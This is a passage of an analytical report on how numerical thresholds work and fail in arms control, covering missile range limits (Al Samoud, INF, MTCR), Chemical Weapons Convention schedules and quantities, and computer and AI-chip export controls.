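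According to CNN (2003), Iraqi officials replied that they had flown the Al Samoud 2 without its guidance system and explosive payload, and that it would not fly as far with them on board. The deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said the missiles overshot by 5 to 15 kilometres because they lacked guidance (RFE/RL, 2003). The officials' point about weight is physically sound, as the table for the hypothetical missile shows, but Aziz's explanation does not account for an overshoot of 33 kilometres. Neither explanation fully shows that the missile complied with the Security Council's rule, because a missile that can reach a city 180 kilometres away with a lighter warhead has that range.

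Blix convened a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States rather than rely on the test flights to settle the question. Specialists from four countries ran separate computer simulations with data that Iraq had supplied (Blix, in *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). The panel agreed unanimously that both declared versions of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 kilometres, so Blix declared the missile prohibited (Blix 2003, in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). The experts asked for more information about the Al Fatah and reached no finding on it. Blix's letter to the Iraqi government did not state what payload the simulations assumed, which left Iraq's main argument without a public answer.

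He ordered Iraq to begin destroying the missiles and their warheads, engines, launch mechanisms and software by 1 March. Iraq complied, and by 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under UN supervision (IAEA (2003)). It had started with about 120 missiles (Dawn's *Baghdad destroys more missiles*). The inspectors then withdrew, and the American-led invasion began on 20 March.

UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) concluded that the design was inherently capable of flying more than 150 kilometres. The wider body could also have held two engines side by side, though the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq was attempting this. The inspectors had also capped propellant mixers at 210 litres to keep Iraq from making large solid-fuel motors. Iraq worked around this by building new mixers within the cap and filling each Al Fatah motor in five batches, but it still had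 trouble making motors that worked.

The 150-kilometre limit lasted longer than most of the limits in the naval and missile treaties, and inspectors destroyed missiles to enforce it. They could do this because the Security Council had imposed the limit on a defeated country, so they did not need that country's consent to judge a missile's capability.

### The INF Treaty's forbidden band

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to build more. The Soviet Union gave up its SS-20, and the United States gave up its Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, among other types.

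The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a total ban was the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling thought would hold. SALT I already counted land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres as intercontinental, so the two agreements left no gap between them. No similar agreement covered missiles with ranges just below 500 kilometres. In the years before the treaty ended, the US Army planned its new Precision Strike Missile for a range of 499 kilometres.

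The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website shows that the parties defined range differently for the two kinds of missile. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, while a new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. This made sense because a cruise missile can fly in circles or stop early, so a test may reveal little about its range, whereas foreign radar can easily detect where a ballistic missile lands. But the ballistic rule did not mention payload, and a country could move a missile out of the band with one long flight.

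Russia appears to have tested its RS-26 missile just far enough to keep it outside the INF Treaty's limits. In May 2012 it flew the missile about 5,800 kilometres, just over the treaty's upper range limit, and then tested it several times at about 2,000. Under the treaty's definition, the one long flight made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, subject to New START instead. Critics suspected that the missile had carried a light payload on that flight and that Russia really wanted an intermediate-range weapon. The US government did not accuse Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with the RS-26.

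The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. The State Department's compliance reports from 2014 to 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, found that Russia had violated its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia.

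In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how he thought Russia had developed the 9M729 cruise missile. The INF Treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land, if the missile was not meant for ground use. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests looked lawful by itself, but by his account they together gave Russia a ground-launched missile of forbidden range. If he was right, Russia had falsely declared the missile's purpose to make the tests appear lawful. Other governments could not easily check the evidence because the United States kept most of it secret, although its NATO allies endorsed the finding.

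Russia made charges of its own, one of them about the Mk 41 launchers at the American missile defence base in Romania. American warships use the same type of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty's counting rule applied to any launcher of a type that had held or fired a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States answered that the launchers ashore had never done so and lacked the equipment to do it. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk 41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said that the arrangement differed from the one in Romania, but the test showed that Russia's worry about the launcher had some basis.

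Russia's other charge was about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift for most of its path, and it covered those launched from the ground to deliver weapons. Read literally, that includes an armed drone that takes off from a runway. The United States replied that the negotiators had meant missiles, which do not return to base as drones do. The American argument about the treaty's purpose was stronger, and Russia had little interest in winning the dispute because it was building armed drones itself. But the 1987 text had no wording that clearly excluded drones.

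The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, citing Russia's 9M729 missile. American officials also noted that China, which had never joined, had many missiles in the banned range. Russia proposed a moratorium on deployment, which NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, rejected as not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

The United States and Russia have since fielded missiles that the INF Treaty would have prohibited. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher called Typhon, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which the Pentagon said was based on the RS-26, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia announced it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying such missiles.

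### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The INF Treaty restricted the missiles two countries could own. Earlier, in April 1987, seven Western governments, including the United States, had announced limits on the missiles they would export. Their Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement rather than a treaty, and now has 35 members. According to NTI, the founders defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could deliver at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Members promise a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of these systems, called Category I. They review other exports, called Category II, case by case.

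MTCR members knew that a seller could quote whichever combination of range and payload fell under the limits. An early version of the regime's technical annex therefore told governments to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". The Al Hussein missile, for example, flew about 600 kilometres with a 350-kilogram warhead, so an exporter could have pointed out that it carried less than 500 kilograms. But with 500 kilograms it would still have flown much farther than 300 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. The rule remains in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which defines payload separately for ballistic missiles, space rockets and cruise missiles.

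Designers have still built missiles close to the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both limits. India and Russia gave their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a longer-range version soon afterward.

The 500-kilogram figure approximated the weight of an early nuclear warhead, but chemical or biological warheads can be much lighter. In January 1993 the members widened the guidelines to cover missiles intended for any weapon of mass destruction, whatever their range and payload. They also put complete systems with a range of 300 kilometres into Category II, regardless of payload. The guidelines now combined numerical limits with a test of intended use, as the launcher count and the ban on bombardment did in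 the example of the two neighbours.

The 1993 guidelines, which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, also listed target and reconnaissance drones as Category I systems if they met both thresholds, though few did at the time. Since then the United States has built large drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, which can carry well over 500 kilograms and stay in the air for a day or more. The regime's definition put them in the same category as ballistic missiles, although members could freely sell piloted fighters that carried several times as much.

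American officials tried to persuade the other members to change this, and in July 2020 the United States acted alone. It said it would use its national discretion to treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The speed threshold was meant to separate drones from cruise missiles, most of which fly faster. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible, gives the official account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of piloted aircraft.

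Supporters argue that the old rule was wrong to restrict drones that fly slowly and return to base, because they resemble aircraft, and that strict American rules had mainly helped China, which is outside the regime, sell its own drones. Critics in Congress objected that the change would put armed drones in the hands of governments that abuse human rights. Arms control advocates warned that the regime depends on members reading the same text in the same way. Russia is also a member, and could claim the same discretion over missiles it wanted to sell.

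Like other numerical limits, the 800-kilometre-per-hour threshold is an imperfect measure of threat, because a drone's speed is a poor guide to whether it is designed to return. Since 2022 Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities. These fly at less than 200 kilometres per hour and explode on their targets. They carry far less than 500 kilograms, so the regime's original limits would not have put them in Category I either.

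## Lists and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–2026

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Unlike the 1925 Geneva Protocol, it forbids states to develop, make or stockpile chemical weapons as well as use them, and it obliges them to destroy any they have. Its 193 members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to their plants and laboratories. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals.

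The negotiators combined a broad prohibition without any numbers with detailed lists and quantities that tell inspectors where to look.

### A rule about purpose and three lists

The Convention's broad prohibition is known as the general purpose criterion. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The type and quantity must also fit the purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent but would struggle to justify a tonne.

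Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, and water companies use it every day, but under the criterion it counts as a chemical weapon when it is used to poison people. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chlorine as a chemical weapon in 2018, when it dropped cylinders of the gas on the town of Douma and killed 43 people.

The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, are in an annex. The drafters wrote that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (text reprinted by the Parliament of Canada). The schedules identify the chemicals that states must report and inspectors may check. In its guidance for companies, the UK government (2016) describes the three schedules as sorted roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons with little or no other use, and Schedule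 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

Some entries in the convention's schedules name a single chemical and others describe a whole family, so nobody can write out a complete list of the chemicals covered. States had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

### What the quantities do

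Under the convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the treaty text in NACWC's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*.

A company may lawfully exceed the other figures, but its government must then declare the plant to the OPCW, and above a second figure the plant becomes open to routine inspection. The amounts in the table are for a year's production. The inspection figures for Schedule 2 are in NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, and those for unlisted chemicals are in the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

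| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: one incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, total for a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

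The last two rows extend inspection beyond the lists. The UK guidance explains that plants making unlisted organic chemicals matter because their equipment is versatile. The negotiators therefore regulated the ability to make weapons as well as particular chemicals, but only at industrial scale.

The parties also had to decide when a mixture had to be declared. The treaty exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical, but governments are meant to consider how easily someone could recover the chemical and how much of it there is. The parties reduced these criteria to percentages. For Schedule 3 and the Schedule 2 ingredients, a plant need not declare a mixture that contains 30 per cent or less. Because this limit depends on concentration and not total weight, a plant could produce 1,000 tonnes a year of a 25 per cent mixture without declaring it, although the mixture would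 contain 250 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, more than eight times the declaration threshold.

The parties did not agree on concentration limits for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009, twelve years after the convention took effect. They exempted mixtures containing up to 1 per cent of such a chemical, and mixtures containing up to 10 per cent if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. Before then, governments applied different cut-offs, so identical plants in two countries could have different duties.

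### Vessel size as a proxy

The convention limits both the quantity of Schedule 1 chemicals and the equipment for making them. With limited exceptions, a state may produce them only at a single small facility approved by its government. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

A vessel's volume is a reasonable proxy for output when workers fill it, wait for the reaction and empty it again. In continuous production, material flows through the equipment without stopping, so a day's output depends on the rate of flow, and a small device can process many times its own volume. The drafters knew this and prohibited continuous operation of production lines at the small facility.

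That closes the gap at the declared facility, where inspectors can see what is installed. Elsewhere, equipment size has become a weaker guide to what a site could produce, because manufacturers of medicines and other fine chemicals increasingly use compact continuous equipment. Inspectors who judge plants by the size of their tanks will underestimate some of them.

The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts to follow changes of this kind. The Board advises the Director-General and reviews science and technology before the convention's review conference every five years. Its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) noted that 3D printing lets people design and make weapons-related equipment in new ways. The Board advised the OPCW to keep in touch with the Missile Technology Control Regime, which faces the same problem.

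### The missing nerve agents

From the 1990s, published accounts alleged that Soviet chemists had secretly developed nerve agents more toxic than those in Schedule 1. The agents became known as Novichoks, from the Russian for "newcomer". Kelle (2022), a former OPCW official, traces the organisation's response in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, but the published accounts contradicted each other and it could not verify them. Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules, and none did, so the lists stayed as negotiated.

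On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also fell ill. Britain told the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council that Russia was very probably responsible, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials. Russia called the accusation unfounded. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified. On 30 June the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died (ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019)).

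In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the use of an unlisted substance should lead the parties to amend the schedules. Italy and Russia then asked the OPCW's staff to prepare changes, apparently without realising that a state had to make a formal proposal. The Director-General had consulted the Advisory Board, which recommended in July that the parties consider listing the new agents.

### How the parties changed Schedule 1

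An ordinary amendment to the convention is very hard to pass. According to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it needs a special conference, a majority vote of all members with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour.

The drafters created a faster procedure for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules. The Director-General evaluates a state's proposal, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. The recommendation stands if no state objects within 90 days. Otherwise, the annual conference of all members decides. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it. Because members don't have to ratify it, a loss of interest or a change of government can't delay it.

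The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted its own package of five additions on 30 November. The joint proposal described two families of chemicals so broadly that, by Kelle's estimate, they cover at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the broad definitions would include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. A narrow definition avoids that, but a chemist can get around it by slightly changing a molecule, as a designer might build a 49-kilometre launcher under a 50-kilometre limit.

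The Council approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, with Russia standing aside. In February it rejected the Russian package, mainly because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of the five additions did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. On 9 April, a few days before the 90-day deadline, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the conference. Russia then dropped the disputed addition. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal and the remaining four Russian additions in two decisions, taken together. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes that Russia changed its position after the others accepted its additions.

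The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General's notice of 10 December 2019, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). That was 600 days after the joint proposal and more than two years after the Salisbury attack. Without the objections, the same steps would have taken about a year.

This was quick by the standards of arms control. The naval powers needed eight years to correct their definition of an aircraft carrier, and the United States and Russia spent nearly four years on missile defence agreements that never took effect. But the conditions were unusual, because people had been poisoned in public, the chemical had been identified, and Russia wanted the others to accept its own proposals.

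### The Navalny case

On 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. He was later flown to Germany, which asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule.

The revision therefore missed a close relative of the chemicals that prompted it, even though it covered enormous families of chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

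Under the general purpose criterion, the poisoning still counted as a use of a chemical weapon, but this did not lead to an explanation. Russia invited an OPCW team and the Director-General said one was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used a procedure in the convention to put questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not answer them. By that November, 55 states were repeating the request for answers. Any of them could also have demanded a challenge inspection of any site in Russia, but none did.

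### The 2021 decision on aerosols

The parties have also adjusted the broad rule. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that made people unconscious and killed well over a hundred hostages. Because the convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a government could argue that such an operation was lawful.

On 1 December 2021 the conference voted 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. According to the Advisory Board's 2023 report, the decision added no compounds to the schedules. The parties instead narrowed one of the permitted purposes.

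This approach suits a group of chemicals with many medical uses, and it will also cover drugs not yet invented. But it does not require states to declare such chemicals, and it gives inspectors no new plants to visit. States that voted against the decision may also dispute that it binds them, whereas a change to the schedules applies to all member states. The Board recommended a working group on these chemicals in 2023, and a year later still listed it as a future topic (OPCW (2024)).

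### Computer-designed chemicals

In 2023 the Board warned the OPCW to watch how easily and quickly people could use AI to design toxic chemicals that are not on any schedule. The agenda of its June 2022 session had already listed talks on different responses to the problem, including one on "list-less challenges" and another on expanding the schedules with chemical software (OPCW, 2022).

In July 2024 the Director-General announced a working group on artificial intelligence under the Board, and its 15 experts worked through 2025. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published in March. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known weapons. Nobody in the experiment made the molecules. Even so, the result shows how much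 faster a model can generate candidate chemicals than the parties can list them, since the parties took 600 days to add four entries.

The working group estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside present controls. It recommends that the OPCW use the same kinds of software to find them first and to locate "blind spots" in the schedules. It is less clear what the parties should do with the results. The schedules are public, so adding a chemical that no weapons programme has discovered would also reveal it. Listing a broad family of chemicals would reveal less but cover more harmless ones.

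Automated laboratories create a different difficulty, because some accept instructions over the internet and run experiments for customers who never handle the materials. Governments have long looked for weapons programmes by monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the working group thinks this may now give them incomplete information. It suggests that software suppliers check who their users are and screen requests, and that the OPCW compile a list of warning signs for national authorities. Like the general purpose criterion, these measures depend on who is asking and why, and no quantity of chemical triggers them.

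### How much an outdated list matters

Gaps in the schedules do little legal harm because the general purpose criterion covers whatever they miss. In 1915, defenders of the gas attack at Ypres could argue that the ban on projectiles did not cover gas released from cylinders. Russia denied responsibility for the Salisbury poisoning, and the agent's absence from the schedules gave it no comparable excuse. Chlorine has never been on a schedule, but the OPCW still made findings against Syria over its use as a weapon.

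The opposing view is that the lists determine what gets verified. According to UK guidance, an OPCW inspection essentially checks whether a plant's declaration is accurate, and companies declare what the rules tell them to. Before 7 June 2020, a laboratory studying Novichok agents to develop protective equipment had no duty to declare that work as Schedule 1 activity. Afterwards, its government had to declare the laboratory, accept an initial inspection and report any transfer of the chemicals to another country. Australia's regulator consulted companies and government bodies and found that nobody there had ever had an interest in making or using the agents (DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*). Alastair Hay, a British toxicologist who attended the 2019 conference, said the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals" (The Wire).

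The rules for unlisted chemicals do not fill this gap, because they apply only from 30 tonnes. Kelle notes that when states negotiated most of the convention in the 1980s, they mainly wanted to prevent the use of chemical weapons in wars between states, which would take large stocks. An assassin needs only a tiny amount. The quantities therefore lost much of their value even for older agents, because the threat had changed.

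Listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, however. States must declare all chemical weapons, listed or not, but a government hiding a weapons programme will not do so, and Britain accused Russia of concealing programmes dating from the 1970s. Lists are more useful for controlling laboratories and companies that intend to obey the rules, and for helping officials who are not chemists. Kelle observes that a customs officer cannot easily tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a scheduled family, let alone what its owner intends.

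Listing a chemical also gives governments a reason to share what they know about it, although they have been slow to do so. The Advisory Board reported in 2023 that gaps in information on the new Schedule 1 chemicals were still hampering inspection, protection and medical treatment. It asked for a workshop on them and had to repeat the request in 2024.

Verification also has weaknesses for chemicals that have long been on the lists. About 90 states send the OPCW declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten. Staff enter the data by hand from submissions that range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Even when a threshold is accurate, they may not have time to compare the resulting declarations with one another. The AI working group recommends software that would extract the data for staff to check. The OPCW could then more easily spot mismatches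 between one country's reported exports of a chemical and another's reported imports.

On balance, the outdated lists did little to weaken the convention's legal prohibitions, but they deprived the parties of much routine knowledge of who was working with the newer agents. The general purpose criterion can make up for that only if some government is willing to accuse another and press for an inspection, and after the Navalny poisoning none went that far. Kelle proposed that the parties use their 2023 review conference to reaffirm that the criterion applies beyond wars between states, but the conference closed on 19 May without agreement on any substantive outcome (CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023)).

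## Computer speed limits in export controls, 1991–2026

Western governments also set numerical limits on the computers their companies could sell. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in Paris, where members could block one another's exports. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members disagreed about which countries to restrict. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each government decides on its own licences and may sell what another has refused to, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress.

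A company needed a licence to sell a restricted country any computer above a stated speed. These speed limits are the closest in arms control to limits on AI training, because both count arithmetic operations, which engineers have made exponentially cheaper. Export controls limit the number of operations per second, whereas AI laws use the total number. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year.

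### The American levels, 1992–2002

The United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's design. An Intel 386, a personal computer chip of the 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for exports above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The military limit rose to 6,500 in February 2000, and that August the government merged the military and civilian limits.

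The table shows how long each level lasted before a computer on the ordinary commercial market passed it. Published speeds exist for only a few dates, so the real times may be shorter.

| Announced | Licence needed above | Commercial machine that passed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Desktop with one Pentium III chip (1,300), by mid-1999 | up to 7 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Office computer with several Pentium IIIs, by mid-1999 | up to 5 years |
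| January 1996 | 2,000 (military) | The same | up to 3½ years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian) | Four-processor computer (24,000), expected in autumn 2000 | under 5 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian) | The same | about 15 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | The same | about 8 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Server with 32 Itanium chips (close to 190,000), by May 2002 | up to 21 months |
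| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same | up to 16 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Hewlett-Packard server with 64 Itanium 2 chips, in 2003 | under 2 years |

The Pentium III figures come from the Arms Control Association. The figures for the four-processor computer come from *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, doubling about once a year. It rose faster than the performance of individual chips. The 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS equalled about nine Pentium IIIs, while the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS equalled about 29 Itaniums, each rated at 6,500 MTOPS.

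The level rose so fast because officials based it on the speed of computers that would soon be on sale. GAO found that they had asked the industry how fast its mass-market machines would be within six months. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so the government set the level at 28,000. It described this in the Federal Register (2000) as "a realistic and enforceable control level".

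This method ignored what the computers could do for a weapons programme. The 1998 defence authorisation act required the president to report on the military uses of machines below each new limit. GAO counted 172 such uses at speeds up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the August 2000 report discussed 22 of them. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. In a 2001 study cited in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Energy Department judged that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Pentagon's needs.

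The computer limit failed differently from the launcher limit in the example of the two neighbours, which stayed at 100 while each launcher became more dangerous. A 10,000-MTOPS machine was as useful to a bomb designer in 2002 as in 1996, but officials raised the limit past it because they no longer thought they could keep such machines out of buyers' hands.

The forecasts behind the limits were sometimes wrong. In December 2001 the White House justified the 190,000 MTOPS level by naming ten companies that would soon sell 32-processor servers. GAO called all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. An industry coalition's letter had prompted the change, and the Commerce Department had not checked the letter's claims with a formal study. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the department approved 15.

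The United States also raised the limit without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, whose limit in 2002 was still 28,000 MTOPS. In 1993 it had similarly raised the limit in its agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested, then raised its own limit only to 1,500.

### Linking small computers

The speed limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could link many machines that were individually below it. By May 1999, advisers to the Commerce Department knew of clusters, built from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Fifty-four Pentium III desktops could have reached that speed if linking them caused no slowdown. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS that the government set in August 2000 was about two fifths of what buyers could already assemble without a licence.

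GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because buyers could link computers that fell under the limit into more powerful clusters. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India had the skill to build clusters.

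The Los Alamos officials added that clusters were harder to run than to build. A manufacturer's supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between disks, while the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of this by hand. In October 2001 a Pentagon analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department disagreed and argued that clusters had made the speed limits unenforceable.

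In 2002 GAO used the Pentagon's view to criticise the higher limit, which would let countries buy machines they had struggled to assemble. This criticism is hard to reconcile with GAO's 2000 finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective. Both could be partly right, since clusters are good substitutes for such machines in some calculations and poor ones in others, but neither review measured how much work a foreign weapons laboratory got out of its clusters.

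Some buyers also broke the rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM computers that Russia reportedly obtained by evading licence requirements and installed at a nuclear weapons centre, and a Sun Microsystems machine that turned up at a Chinese military research institute. American officials were supposed to inspect exported computers, but the Chinese government decided when they could visit. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding.

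Three reviews in 2000 and 2001, by GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommended abandoning MTOPS. One alternative was to restrict the switches and cables that join computers into clusters. Critics answered that other countries sold the same equipment cheaply, but American regulators returned to the idea of restricting it two decades later.

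### The new unit of 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, explained the reasons in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had been adapted to do very quickly to play sound and video. This ability could double a computer's rating without making it much better at scientific work. The formula also didn't distinguish between machines assembled from ordinary processors and vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers. The Pentagon considered vector computers far more useful for weapons work.

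The new unit counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies a vector computer's speed by 0.9 and an ordinary machine's by 0.3. Under the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a buyer could get an ordinary machine of up to 2.5 teraflops (0.75 / 0.3) without a licence, but a vector computer of only up to 0.83 teraflops (0.75 / 0.9).

The new unit was a better proxy for the danger, but officials still set the threshold largely according to the computing power other countries could already get. The Bureau cited Chinese clusters of ordinary processors that already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress again fell short of what the law required.

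Regulators had stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because it mattered little to simulations of nuclear explosions. Most computation in modern AI models uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so regulators needed another unit when AI became the concern.

### The A800 and H800

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau began to restrict exports to China of individual chips used to train AI models. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

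Processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Because the formula includes length, a designer cannot change a chip's rating just by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers.

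The threshold for data exchange was meant to limit clusters. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results, so slow links leave chips waiting. But a chip was restricted only if it reached both thresholds, so its maker could avoid the controls by falling short on either one.

Nvidia cut the links and kept the speed. The table gives approximate figures from its published specifications.

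| Chip | Processing performance | Links to other chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The 4,800 threshold was just below the speed of the A100, which had been on the market since 2020 and was the strongest chip Nvidia was then selling in quantity. The H800 was three times as fast as the limit but still legal to export.

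### Total processing performance and the H20

The Bureau responded a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, removed the limit on data transfer speed between chips and required a licence for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800.

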